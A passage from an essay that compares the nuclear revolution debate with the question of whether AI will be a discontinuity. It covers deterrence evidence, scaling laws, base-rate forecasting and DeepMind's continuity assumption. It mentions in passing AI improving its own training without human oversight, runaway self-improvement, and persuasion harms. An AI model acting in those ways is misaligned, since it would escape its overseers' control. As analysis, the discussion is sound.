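The theory also depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike. In Gavin's roundtable, the political scientist Charles Glaser estimates that destroying between a few tens and a few hundred targets would bring down a superpower's society. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed about 10,000 strategic warheads. The table shows the average number of surviving weapons for arsenals of different sizes. The figures in its last column hold if each weapon independently has a 1% chance of surviving.

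| Weapons before the attack | Survivors if the attacker destroys 90% | Survivors if the attacker destroys 99% | Chance that none survive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | practically zero |

If each of twenty weapons has a 10% chance of surviving an attack, the chance of destroying them all is only 12%. Better sensors and more accurate missiles lower each weapon's chance of survival, so they can turn a small arsenal from a fairly safe deterrent into a tempting target, while a superpower's arsenal remains deadly. But this calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. That assumption fails if the attacker destroys the command system, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch.

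### Twenty years from Hiroshima to mutual vulnerability

The dates offer a test of the theory. If the leap in explosive power alone changed the rules, governments should have behaved differently from 1945. If mutual vulnerability changed them, the shift should have come later. Craig and Amadae summarise a chronology from Lieber and Press (2021), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. The chronology appears below beside the main confrontations of each period.

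| Period | Soviet ability to retaliate | Confrontations |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | none, because only the United States had the bomb | Soviet blockade of West Berlin |
| 1950–55 | a few weapons that might get through | Korean War |
| 1956–60 | a small force that might partly survive | Soviet ultimatum over Berlin |
| 1962–64 | retaliation assured | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1965–90 | each side able to destroy the other | arms race and wars fought through allies |

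The American monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little leverage. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June that year the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, after it had become clear that the airlift could sustain the city. The communists won the civil war in China a few months later.

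The bomb may still have restrained Stalin. He did not order his forces to shoot down the transport aircraft, and fear of atomic attack may have been one reason. But there is little sign that the monopoly made him give up anything important. With so few bombs and such slow bombers, the United States could not promise a quick victory.

China had no atomic bombs when it went to war in Korea in late 1950 against the United States, which had hundreds. Soviet pilots also fought American ones there, so two countries that had tested nuclear weapons were already shooting at each other, although on a small scale, and both governments kept quiet about it.

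Leaders became cautious earlier than the theory requires. In 1959, British prime minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom. Craig and Amadae point out that the United States made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba despite its massive nuclear superiority. During the Cuban crisis of October 1962, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union could not yet destroy the United States, but it could probably have destroyed several American cities and much of Western Europe, which was enough to make Kennedy hold back.

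The jump in explosive power in 1945 thus came about twenty years before full mutual vulnerability. States began to change their behavior somewhere in between, as hydrogen bombs and missiles made even a partly successful retaliatory strike unbearable. This timing supports vulnerability as the cause much better than it supports the jump in 1945, but it does not support a precise threshold.

### Threats that deter and threats that compel

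A deterrent threat is meant to stop an opponent from acting, while a compellent threat is meant to make the opponent do something, such as withdraw from territory. According to the theory, nuclear weapons should be better at deterring than at compelling, because governments usually fight harder to keep something than to acquire it.

The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* summarises a book in which Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. They found that nuclear-armed states have no more leverage in territorial disputes than other states, do not blackmail rivals more often, and make concessions just as often in high-stakes confrontations. Sechser and Fuhrmann supplement the statistics with forty case studies of nuclear weapons in crises, eleven of which involve the United States.

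Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that compellent threats work better if the challenger could credibly seize what it wants and if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. A nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed province but cannot seize it. Using one would also bring worldwide condemnation and perhaps retaliation, so the target has good reason to doubt the threat.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that researchers on both sides of this debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies do not properly account for how states choose their disputes. Suppose a nuclear-armed state wants concessions from a hundred countries. Fifty anticipate trouble and give in before it openly threatens them, and fifteen of the other fifty give in after an open threat. A study of open threats would find a 30% success rate, although the state won concessions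 from 65 of the 100 countries. The bias can also run the other way if nuclear-armed states make threats only when they expect to win.

This problem is even worse for deterrence. When deterrence works completely, no attack happens, and nobody can tell whether fear prevented one or nobody was planning one. The finding that nuclear weapons compel poorly is therefore well supported for open threats but uncertain for quiet pressure. The finding that they deter relies more heavily on what leaders said and wrote.

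### The rivalry that did not stop

The theory's other predictions were much less accurate than its prediction of peace. The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, competed for allies on every continent and kept trying to gain a nuclear advantage. Four books published in 2020 and 2021 argue that the superpowers had sensible reasons for this.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied declassified American documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Green's book, Mahnken agrees with him that American policymakers of the 1970s were not convinced that the nuclear balance had become a stalemate. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, thought that the amount of damage the Soviet Union could do in return would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Green found that the United States used arms control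 to compete. It sought limits on the number of weapons, where it feared the Soviet Union could build faster, and kept its freedom to improve accuracy and put several warheads on each missile, where it was ahead.

Green also identifies gaps in the theory's logic. Both sides can believe they are defending the status quo, as they did over Berlin, and each then expects the other to back down. A government that wrongly thinks it could win a nuclear war also has good reason to stand firm, while one that correctly sees a stalemate has reason to give way. It is therefore worth spending money to influence an opponent's beliefs as well as on weapons.

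Soviet documents show that leaders in Moscow considered the stalemate less secure than Jervis had assumed. Austin Long, who has worked with Green, discusses this evidence in Gavin's roundtable. A secret American review concluded that the Soviet force of the late 1970s, with more than 7,000 strategic weapons, was highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. In the 1980s an adviser to the Soviet defence ministry estimated that the country's land-based missiles could hit 80 targets in retaliation, while planners thought they needed to hit 200. Soviet leaders feared that an attack could kill the only person with authority to order retaliation, so they built Perimetr, a partly automatic system that could launch the missiles without further orders once they had switched it on.

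These figures show that a government can have thousands of weapons and still not feel safe enough to stop competing. By Long's estimate, the Soviet Union was spending between 16% and 25% of its national output on the military competition in the early 1980s, compared with at most 7% or 8% in the United States. None of this shows that the United States could have won. Hitting eighty targets would have been a catastrophe that no American president had reason to accept, and would have taken ten times the number of bombs that Macmillan thought would finish Britain.

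Lieber and Press mainly model attacks and compare the forces states have built. They argue that better accuracy, sensors, communications and artificial intelligence are making arsenals easier to find and destroy. In their view, a small arsenal can deter an attack in peacetime but invite one once a war has begun, because the enemy then has both a motive and an opportunity to destroy it. They expect states to keep building weapons to avoid this vulnerability.

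Gavin's evidence comes from diplomatic history, especially American efforts to stop other countries from getting the bomb. He argues that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons because a country that has them can refuse American demands. It would have had little reason to object if the weapons simply made everyone safe. Mark Bell compares what Britain, South Africa and the United States did after they acquired the bomb, and finds that the weapons gave governments more freedom to pursue the goals they already had, which differed between countries.

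All four books accept that nuclear weapons have made major war less likely between the states that have them. Avey notes that the books do little to prove this, and that their arguments give reasons to doubt it. If the theory is wrong about arms races, alliances and crises, it might be right about war only by coincidence.

### Were the leaders wrong, or the theory?

Defenders of the theory can answer the evidence of arms racing by pointing out that Jervis never claimed American leaders accepted his advice, and that he wrote partly because they were ignoring it. In Mahnken's roundtable, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that Green has tested a recommendation as though it were a forecast. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, similarly complains that Green attacks a straw man.

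Green answered that advice also implies predictions. If the theory is right that competition was pointless, only mistakes or private interests can explain why governments competed for decades. He looked for signs that arms makers, military bureaucracies or Congress had forced reluctant presidents to compete, and concluded that the presidents had wanted to.

Craig and Amadae reply that a policy can last for decades without being rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought in Vietnam for a decade, and its leaders defended both policies as strategically necessary. Craig and Amadae also distinguish the officers who planned nuclear wars from the politicians who would have had to start one. The planners always wanted to win, but the politicians backed away when war came close.

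Sagan gives an example of how far military plans could depart from political leaders' orders. In 1974 American leaders ordered that nuclear war plans include a way to spare Soviet cities, so that a limited war might stay limited. In the 1980s officials discovered that military planners had defined "city" in a way that meant an attack intended to spare cities would have destroyed them. Green accepts that presidents did not always get what they wanted, but argues that this supports his view, because civilians had wanted the more competitive plan and the military had held on to something closer to all-out destruction.

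In his response, Jervis conceded that he had assumed submarines and missiles made both arsenals safe, and he now thought this had not been true of the Soviet Union. He also had not realised how strongly American leaders hoped to escape vulnerability. But he maintained that, in their dealings with each other, leaders on both sides acted as if all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. Jervis observed that no leaders could have said this about war before nuclear weapons.

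The two sides disagree less than the titles of their books suggest. Green thinks the United States came close to escaping the stalemate and gained something from trying, but never escaped it. Jasen Castillo, who largely accepts Green's account, adds that even a successful American first strike would probably have left enough Soviet weapons to kill tens of millions of people. The main remaining disagreement is whether partial advantages were worth pursuing for the influence they might bring, even though they could not have brought a victory worth having.

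#### The use of losing control

Avey's own answer to the sceptics starts from the risk of accidents. If nuclear arsenals were perfectly controlled, conventional war would be safer, because each side could trust the other not to destroy itself on purpose. But leaders fear losing control, and that fear keeps them away from war even when neither side would choose to escalate. The fear grows during a crisis, when armed forces prepare unfamiliar weapons and leaders discover what their orders mean in practice. When an American spy plane accidentally strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban crisis, Kennedy said, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word."

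On this account, arms racing can coexist with peace, because governments compete when war seems remote and hold back as it approaches. Some of the vulnerabilities that the sceptics describe would even strengthen this restraint, because nervous governments put their weapons on alert, and the greater risk of an accident frightens leaders away from war. But such an accident could also start a war. Avey acknowledges this and leaves open how much risk would be best.

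His account also makes sense of the main exception, the 1999 war between Pakistan and India in the Kargil district of Kashmir. It is the only conflict that the Correlates of War project, a widely used dataset, counts as a war between two nuclear-armed states. Avey draws on research by Bell and Julia MacDonald, who found a low risk of accidental escalation there because the fighting was remote, India kept tight control of its weapons, and the two governments had clear limits and ways to communicate. India decided early not to widen the war, partly because Pakistan's looser control of its weapons made a larger conflict more dangerous. Bell uses the same war as evidence that nuclear weapons had made Pakistan bolder. Both claims can be true, since the weapons could have encouraged Pakistan to start a small war while also discouraging India from expanding it.

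Avey adds that the sceptics rely heavily on the United States, which is an unusual case because it promised to defend dozens of allies with nuclear weapons. A threat to retaliate for an attack on New York is much easier to believe than a promise to put New York at risk to defend Hamburg. Britain and France, which mostly had to deter attacks on themselves, built far smaller forces and behaved more as Jervis would have advised. China did the same for decades, though it is now expanding its arsenal quickly.

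The argument has since moved towards the value of having more nuclear weapons than an opponent. H-Diplo's *Roundtable 16-33* (2025), to which Avey contributed, discusses James Lebovic's book on whether such superiority helps a state coerce others. Another case came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to stop. India struck much deeper into Pakistan than it had in 1999. This weakens any claim that nuclear-armed neighbours will not fight, but neither side tried to invade or defeat the other.

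### One history and no control

The clearest change in kind is that nuclear-armed great powers no longer see conquering one another as a usable policy. France, Germany and Russia had all planned such wars within living memory in 1945, and their governments had expected one side to win. Nuclear-armed states still invade countries without nuclear weapons, as Russia did in Ukraine in 2022, and they may do so more confidently because other powers hesitate to intervene. Arms races, alliances and spying continued in different forms. Stopping other countries from getting the bomb became a major aim of foreign policy, which the theory had given governments little reason to expect.

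Whether the weapons caused the peace among great powers is harder to establish. John Mueller's 1988 paper *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* argues that they were not needed, disputing the claim by Robert Art and Waltz that fear of nuclear escalation had made war between America and Russia practically impossible. Mueller thought major war was already becoming obsolete, because the world wars had shown rich countries how much they had to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Dropping Out of the War System* presents his case that crediting nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war assumes that one would otherwise have happened. But the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people, and both it and America were fairly content with what they held.

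The main objection to Mueller is that Europe had already learned this lesson in 1918 and went to war again in 1939. In a conventional war, a clever plan can bring victory with relatively few losses, as Germany's did against France in six weeks in 1940. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* argues that nuclear weapons removed this temptation because their effects were beyond doubt, though it accepts that nobody can prove or disprove Mueller's alternative history.

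The length of the peace between great powers is weaker evidence for the effect of nuclear weapons than it looks. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in at least seven wars, two of which were world wars. If the risk each year had stayed constant at the rate for all seven, the chance of no such war in the 73 years since the fighting in Korea ended would be about 2%, so something probably changed. If only world wars count, the chance is about 32%, and the peace could easily be luck. Neither figure shows that nuclear weapons were the cause, because the division of the world between two superpowers, growing trade, new international institutions and the memory of 1945 all arrived at about the same time as the bomb.

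Avey reports mixed results from statistical studies that compare pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons and allow for other common causes of war. There are few nuclear-armed pairs to study, and states often acquire the bomb because they already have dangerous enemies. Even a before-and-after comparison of India and Pakistan is hard to interpret. They fought large wars in 1965 and 1971 and have fought none as large since their nuclear tests in 1998. But they also fought none as large in the 27 years before the tests, and for roughly the last ten of those years both could probably have assembled a bomb.

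The best evidence of cause comes from records of what leaders said and did during the crises, which show them holding back for fear of nuclear war. These records make it very likely that the weapons affected how the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba ended, but they do not show that war would have followed without them. Gavin doubts that the United States would have guaranteed West Berlin, a city a hundred miles inside enemy territory, if it had not been able to threaten nuclear war, so without the bomb the Berlin crisis might not have happened at all.

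## What would show, before or after the fact, that AI is a threshold

Historians still disagree about what nuclear weapons changed, but more than five years before the first test, two physicists estimated how powerful one would be. They could do this because they had a theory of how the explosion would work. People forecasting AI mostly rely on trend lines, past cases and expert opinion, and any of these can miss a threshold.

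### How physicists foresaw the bomb

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". In the wording that Badash (1986) gives, he was speaking only of the means and knowledge of the time, and on those terms he was right, though the remark is now famous as a failure of foresight. After reading about the speech in a London newspaper, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it released two neutrons for each one it absorbed and there was enough of it in one place.

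Szilard did not know of any such element. He first suspected beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. His 1934 patent application relied partly on neutron clusters, for which he had no good evidence, and the devices it described would not have worked. He wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one, but physicists showed little interest. A careful forecaster in 1934 would have given his idea a low probability and could not have put a date on it.

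Fission, discovered in December 1938, was the missing reaction. Even then, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant and Fermi said 10%, which Rabi did not consider remote for something that might kill them.

Most physicists were then thinking about natural uranium, which is more than 99% uranium-238 and absorbs too many neutrons to explode. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned as follows:

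1. A fast neutron travels about 2.6 centimetres through the metal before it splits an atom.
2. A sphere loses neutrons through its surface as fast as fission produces them when its radius is about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. Such a sphere weighs about 600 grams, which is the critical mass.
3. In a larger sphere, the number of neutrons multiplies by about 2.7 every four billionths of a second, so much of the uranium splits before the heat blows it apart.
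4. A sphere of twice the critical radius, weighing 4.7 kilograms, would release about a tenth of its fission energy. A five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite.

The same theory showed which designs would fail. In a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, each step of the chain reaction would take at least ten thousand times as long, so the uranium would push itself apart after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

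The trend in explosives gave no indication of how powerful an atomic bomb would be. Extending it from 1940 to 1945 gives a 0.7% improvement, whereas by Frisch and Peierls's formula, each kilogram of uranium in their bomb would release nearly two million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

Some of Frisch and Peierls's numbers were badly wrong. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern critical mass as about 46 kilograms, 77 times their estimate, and attributes the error to their overestimate of how easily a neutron splits an atom. Critical mass depends on the cube of that quantity, so an error of a little over fourfold would explain the difference. Their summary for officials, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, put the bomb's energy at 1,000 tons of dynamite, about a fifteenth of what the Hiroshima bomb released.

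Their main conclusion still held because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms as easily as 600 grams. The error mattered much more for cost and timing. They thought a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of enriched uranium a day. At that rate, the critical mass they had estimated would take six days to make and the real one about fifteen months.

They also foresaw part of the political result. As Reed recounts, they warned that if Germany was building such a bomb, the only effective reply would be to threaten it with a similar one. Their memorandum led Britain to set up a committee, whose 1941 report strongly influenced the American programme.

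People could have the right theory and still not use it. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear programme, had worked out enough about reactors by early 1940 to make a similar rough estimate, but in August 1945, after Hiroshima, he was still talking about a critical mass of tons.

### What scaling laws can and cannot predict

The best-known regularities in AI are scaling laws, which are curves researchers fit to show how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. Each tenfold increase in computing power typically removes about the same share of the remaining error that training can remove. If that share is a fifth, about half the removable error is left after three such increases. A developer can therefore train small models and estimate how well a model a thousand times larger will predict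 text.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, counts the continued accuracy of scaling laws as a sign that AI is developing normally. But the curves do not predict which tasks a model with a given error can do, when anyone will be able to afford the computing power, or whether a new training method will replace the current curve with another. They also have no equivalent of the critical mass, which Frisch and Peierls derived from measurements made below it. A smooth curve fitted to past models continues smoothly whether or not there is a threshold ahead.

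A trend line can still be enough to predict an event if the event is a point on the same scale. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a graph in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who extended the trend in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a computer would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most forecasts of AI have been less accurate, perhaps because they tried to predict general machine intelligence, which has no agreed scale.

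*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a less successful extrapolation. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

AI's closest equivalent to a critical mass is the point where r, the returns to research, passes 1 and software progress starts to speed itself up. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong about the critical mass by a factor of 77 and still be right that a bomb was possible. But estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and an error of a factor of two can reverse the conclusion about whether software progress would speed itself up.

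Without a better theory, people rely on judgement. Fisher and Severini argue that experts' disagreement about whether AI will transform society comes mainly from different beliefs about how technology changes over time, and much less from disputes about technical facts. Surveys suggest that these beliefs are not very stable. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The later survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, and this 69-year gap is hard to explain by the extra time employers would need to adopt the machines. Changing the wording of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

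### Forecasting from base rates

Forecasters who distrust theories and experts often begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. AI Impacts' record of past technologies implies about a 0.1% chance each year that a given trend will have a large robust discontinuity. The chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Across ten independent trends, that chance rises to about 10%, and across fifty, to about 39%.

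The figure is difficult to apply to AI, partly because the same data produce very different estimates depending on how one counts. About 1.4% of new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large robust discontinuities. An AI index that sets four records a year will set forty in a decade, and at that rate the chance that at least one is a large discontinuity is 1 − 0.986⁴⁰, or 43%. The two estimates differ so much because most of the older metrics went years or decades between records.

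Neither 1% nor 43% is a good forecast, because AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, and a hundred-year jump is practically impossible when progress is as fast as AI's. The base rate is therefore almost no help in estimating the chance of a smaller jump that could still have serious effects. AI tests are also far from independent, since one new model can raise scores on nearly all of them on the same day.

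Other forecasters compare AI with whole periods of upheaval. Makrehchi lists seven, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a true singularity because societies eventually learned to govern the results. But if each upheaval had a 20% chance of becoming ungovernable, all seven would still stay governable about 21% of the time. Makrehchi also chose which upheavals to include, and no list could include one that left nobody alive to record it.

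*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to this reasoning. It argues that if past failed predictions of a break count against every new one, nothing could ever be a greater change than what came before. That overstates the problem, because a base rate makes a break unlikely without ruling it out, and strong evidence can outweigh it. The essay is more persuasive when it questions whether electricity is the right comparison for a technology that may do people's thinking for them, since counting past cases can't settle which ones are similar enough to include.

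### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. One reason is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard on improvements. Another is that general capability combines skill at many separate problems, so sudden advances on a few of them largely average out.

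Averaging many skills into one index can hide sudden jumps in each of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 100 skills, and each skill jumps from 10% to 90% at a random time over ten years. In most years the index will rise by five to eleven points. But averaging hides the jumps only if they happen independently. If one new method makes sixty of the skills jump in the same month, the index rises by 48 points that month.

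The bomb is a difficult case for the argument about heavily researched fields. Chemists and armies had spent centuries improving explosives, but the leap came from physicists studying the atomic nucleus. Intensive work on one method uses up its easy gains, but it does not rule out a much better method that nobody has tried. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to AI that learns in broadly the same way as today's models, and their argument is stronger for AI of that kind.

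Shah and colleagues distinguish jumps relative to inputs from jumps relative to the calendar. Suppose each tenfold increase in inputs adds 20 points to an index, and inputs normally grow tenfold a year. If automated research then multiplies inputs by a thousand in a single year, the index rises by 60 points that year instead of 20, even though each tenfold increase still adds 20. They assume continuity only relative to inputs, set no limit on the pace in calendar time, and think a runaway feedback loop is plausible.

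This makes the assumption much weaker than a claim that AI will give people time to react. It also does not cover a company or government that suddenly spends far more than anyone else, because the inputs would then have jumped too. And it can become hard to test if research done by AI systems counts as an input, because almost any acceleration can then be attributed to more input. A fair test would need a measure of research effort that does not depend on the results, and the amount of useful research an AI contributes is harder to measure that way than the number of chips.

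### Combining a trend, a new slope and a jump

A forecaster does not have to choose one of these views. In an invented example, an index has been rising by 20 points a year, and the forecaster wants to know whether it will gain at least 55 points in the next two years. The forecaster considers three possibilities and assumes that about two thirds of outcomes fall within ten points of the expected gain.

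| Possibility | Probability | Expected gain in two years | Chance of at least 55 points | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 75% | 40 | 7% | 5% |
| A new slope of 35 points a year | 20% | 70 | 93% | 19% |
| A jump of 20 points on top of the old trend | 5% | 60 | 69% | 3% |
| All three | 100% | | | 27% |

Someone who extended only the most likely trend would answer 7%. The combined answer is nearly four times as high, mostly because it includes a possibility that the forecaster considers unlikely.

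The same method shows how much early results should change the probabilities. Suppose the jump could come at any time in the two years, and half-year gains usually fall within five points of what each possibility predicts. If the index gains 18 points in the first six months, instead of the 10 predicted by the old trend, the probability of a new slope rises from 20% to 48%. If it gains 30 points, a jump becomes the most likely explanation, at 58%, and the probability that the old trend is continuing falls to about 1%. The following six months would help distinguish a jump from a new slope, because after a jump the index should return to gaining about 10 points each half-year.

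The starting probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. A jump of 20 points is only one year of progress here, so AI Impacts' 0.1% can't be used to estimate how likely such a jump is. Forecasters also have few past forecasts of advanced AI to check themselves against, a lack that Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses.

### Five tests, applied to the bomb

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still developing like earlier technologies. With some adaptation, they also work for the atomic bomb. The bomb is the standard example of a technological break, so any good test for such breaks should identify it as one.

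| Test | What would point to a break | Result for the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models suddenly fail in many areas | Break, because the trend in explosives failed |
| Self-improvement | AI materially improves its own training, testing or use without human oversight | No break, because bombs did not design bombs |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Mostly no break, because deterrence and treaties followed |
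| Resources | Computing power, energy and data stop being limits | No break, because bomb material was scarce and expensive |
| Absorption | Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months | No break, because ordinary economic life went on |

The bomb was a normal technology by most of these tests. Makrehchi partly accepts this, since he thinks nuclear weapons endangered civilisation while ordinary life continued. But his tests mainly detect a loss of control or an economic upheaval. They don't detect a change in the strategies governments can use, which is the change most scholars of the bomb argue about.

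The forecastability test is also weak because, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, a predictable change can still be discontinuous. The first intercontinental missile was a jump even though the trend in rockets made it predictable. AI could likewise follow its scaling laws exactly and still reach a point where it can do something new and dangerous.

The self-improvement test depends too much on whether people oversee the changes. A company could have people approve every change its AI proposes and still have self-sustaining feedback, while another might let an AI adjust its own training unsupervised and gain almost nothing. A better test would measure how much each improvement speeds up the next.

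### The predictions Narayanan and Kapoor offer

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions that could count against their own view if they turn out wrong. They do not expect AI to be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts forecasting with chess, where programs gain enormously from calculation. Much of politics, in their view, may be unpredictable for anyone, and a trained team with simple software may already be close to the limit of what can be forecast.

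Forecasting AI has improved quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good predictions. The institute had earlier projected that this would not happen until mid-2027. The results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. If one leading system, from Cassi AI, were only as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still show an advantage as large as the one observed about 41% of the time by chance.

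Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A separate comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus was less favourable to AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, standard models in May 2026 were approaching the accuracy of the site's combined user forecast but were far less accurate than its professional forecasters. The comparison excluded systems built specifically for forecasting.

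Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. The second has hardly been properly tested. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes it as already close to false and cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But changing one's opinion in a debate requires no sacrifice, and the prediction is about people acting against their own interests. The essay also mentions people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious evidence of harm, but they do not compare AI with trained people.

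Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that raises human ability, so when AI is compared with people who use it, a better model can improve both sides. Their critic answers that this makes it nearly impossible for AI ever to pull ahead. Chess suggests settling this by comparing a person working with an AI against the same AI alone. For some years, teams of people and computers played better than computers alone, until around 2013 the human partner stopped adding anything. If the same happened in forecasting, law or AI research, it would be much clearer evidence of a break than a high exam score.

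Even if both predictions failed, that would not refute their main argument, because it is about how slowly society adopts AI. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. They plan to test it with an early-warning system that would show when AI agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If an agent passed that level and the field still changed slowly, that would support their argument, while change within months would count heavily against it.

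### Where the two camps would part

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three forecasters behind AI 2027 agreed on a more decisive test. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. Both sides accept that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also agree that AI will remain a broadly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, although the AI 2027 forecasters think it may stop being one somewhat earlier.

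The two camps expect much the same of the next few years, so events in that period will provide very little evidence about which is right. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about those years and found none. Both sides thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be much surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

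Both camps predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction failed in May 2026, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. This is evidence that AI is gaining abilities faster than either camp expected, which somewhat favours the AI 2027 forecasters, but it does not show how quickly society will change.

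The AI Futures Project's forecast of a self-improvement loop also has a deadline. If AI research still depends on people in 2036, that will count strongly against the forecast. A ten-year test is little help to people who have to prepare, so Sarma and colleagues suggest earlier signs. Forecasts of long timelines would need revising if AI could complete software projects that take several weeks by itself, or if it had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

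Both signs are concrete, but neither is easy to measure. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm that an AI can handle several weeks of work. "Half of AI research" could mean half the hours, cost or steps, and an AI that did the easiest half would have a much smaller effect than one that chose the experiments. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect signs at once, including private benchmarks and researchers' own reports.

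### Evidence for each kind of break

A single test cannot cover all five meanings of discontinuity, because each one needs different evidence and some become visible much earlier than others.

| Meaning | What would establish it for AI | What would count against it | Could anyone see it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump on a metric | One model scores far above a forecast made beforehand, including on new tests that its developer did not train for | New records stay within the forecast range, or the lead disappears on new tests | Rarely, unless a theory reveals a large untapped gain or someone is preparing a huge increase in spending |
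| A sudden new ability | AI starts to complete a whole task reliably enough to use, when earlier systems were no help with it | Earlier systems already did useful parts of the task, with people checking their work | Often, if forecasters know the minimum that users need and track errors on each step |
| A new growth rate | Many models over several years improve faster than before, in real work as well as on benchmarks | The pace returns to normal, or the speed-up appears only in tasks a computer can check | Seldom; it usually takes a year or more of results to confirm |
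| Self-sustaining feedback | Progress keeps accelerating while staff, chips and spending stay level | Progress slows when those inputs stop growing | Partly, if companies measure how much each improvement speeds up the next |
| New rules of conflict | Governments abandon a strategy they had relied on, or adopt one they had thought impossible, and their records show that AI was the reason | Rivals find effective defences, and war plans and alliances continue much as before | In outline, as Frisch and Peierls foresaw deterrence, but confirmation could take decades |

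## What each view advises governments and AI developers to do

A government can wait for evidence before regulating a technology only if the first clear warning leaves enough time to act. Suppose hospitals need three years to secure their computers against attacks by AI. If small attacks begin five years before devastating ones, a government can wait for the small attacks and still act in time. With only one year between them, hospitals would have to start work before the first attack.

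People who expect gradual change think warnings will come early and society can recover from its mistakes. People who expect a threshold want some safeguards in place before AI crosses it, because afterwards it may be too late to add them. The speed of change matters as much as its smoothness. Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes continuous progress, which would let developers test safeguards on weaker models first. But progress could be continuous and still fast enough to leave only a few weeks for each test.

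### Resilience, and the case against restricting AI

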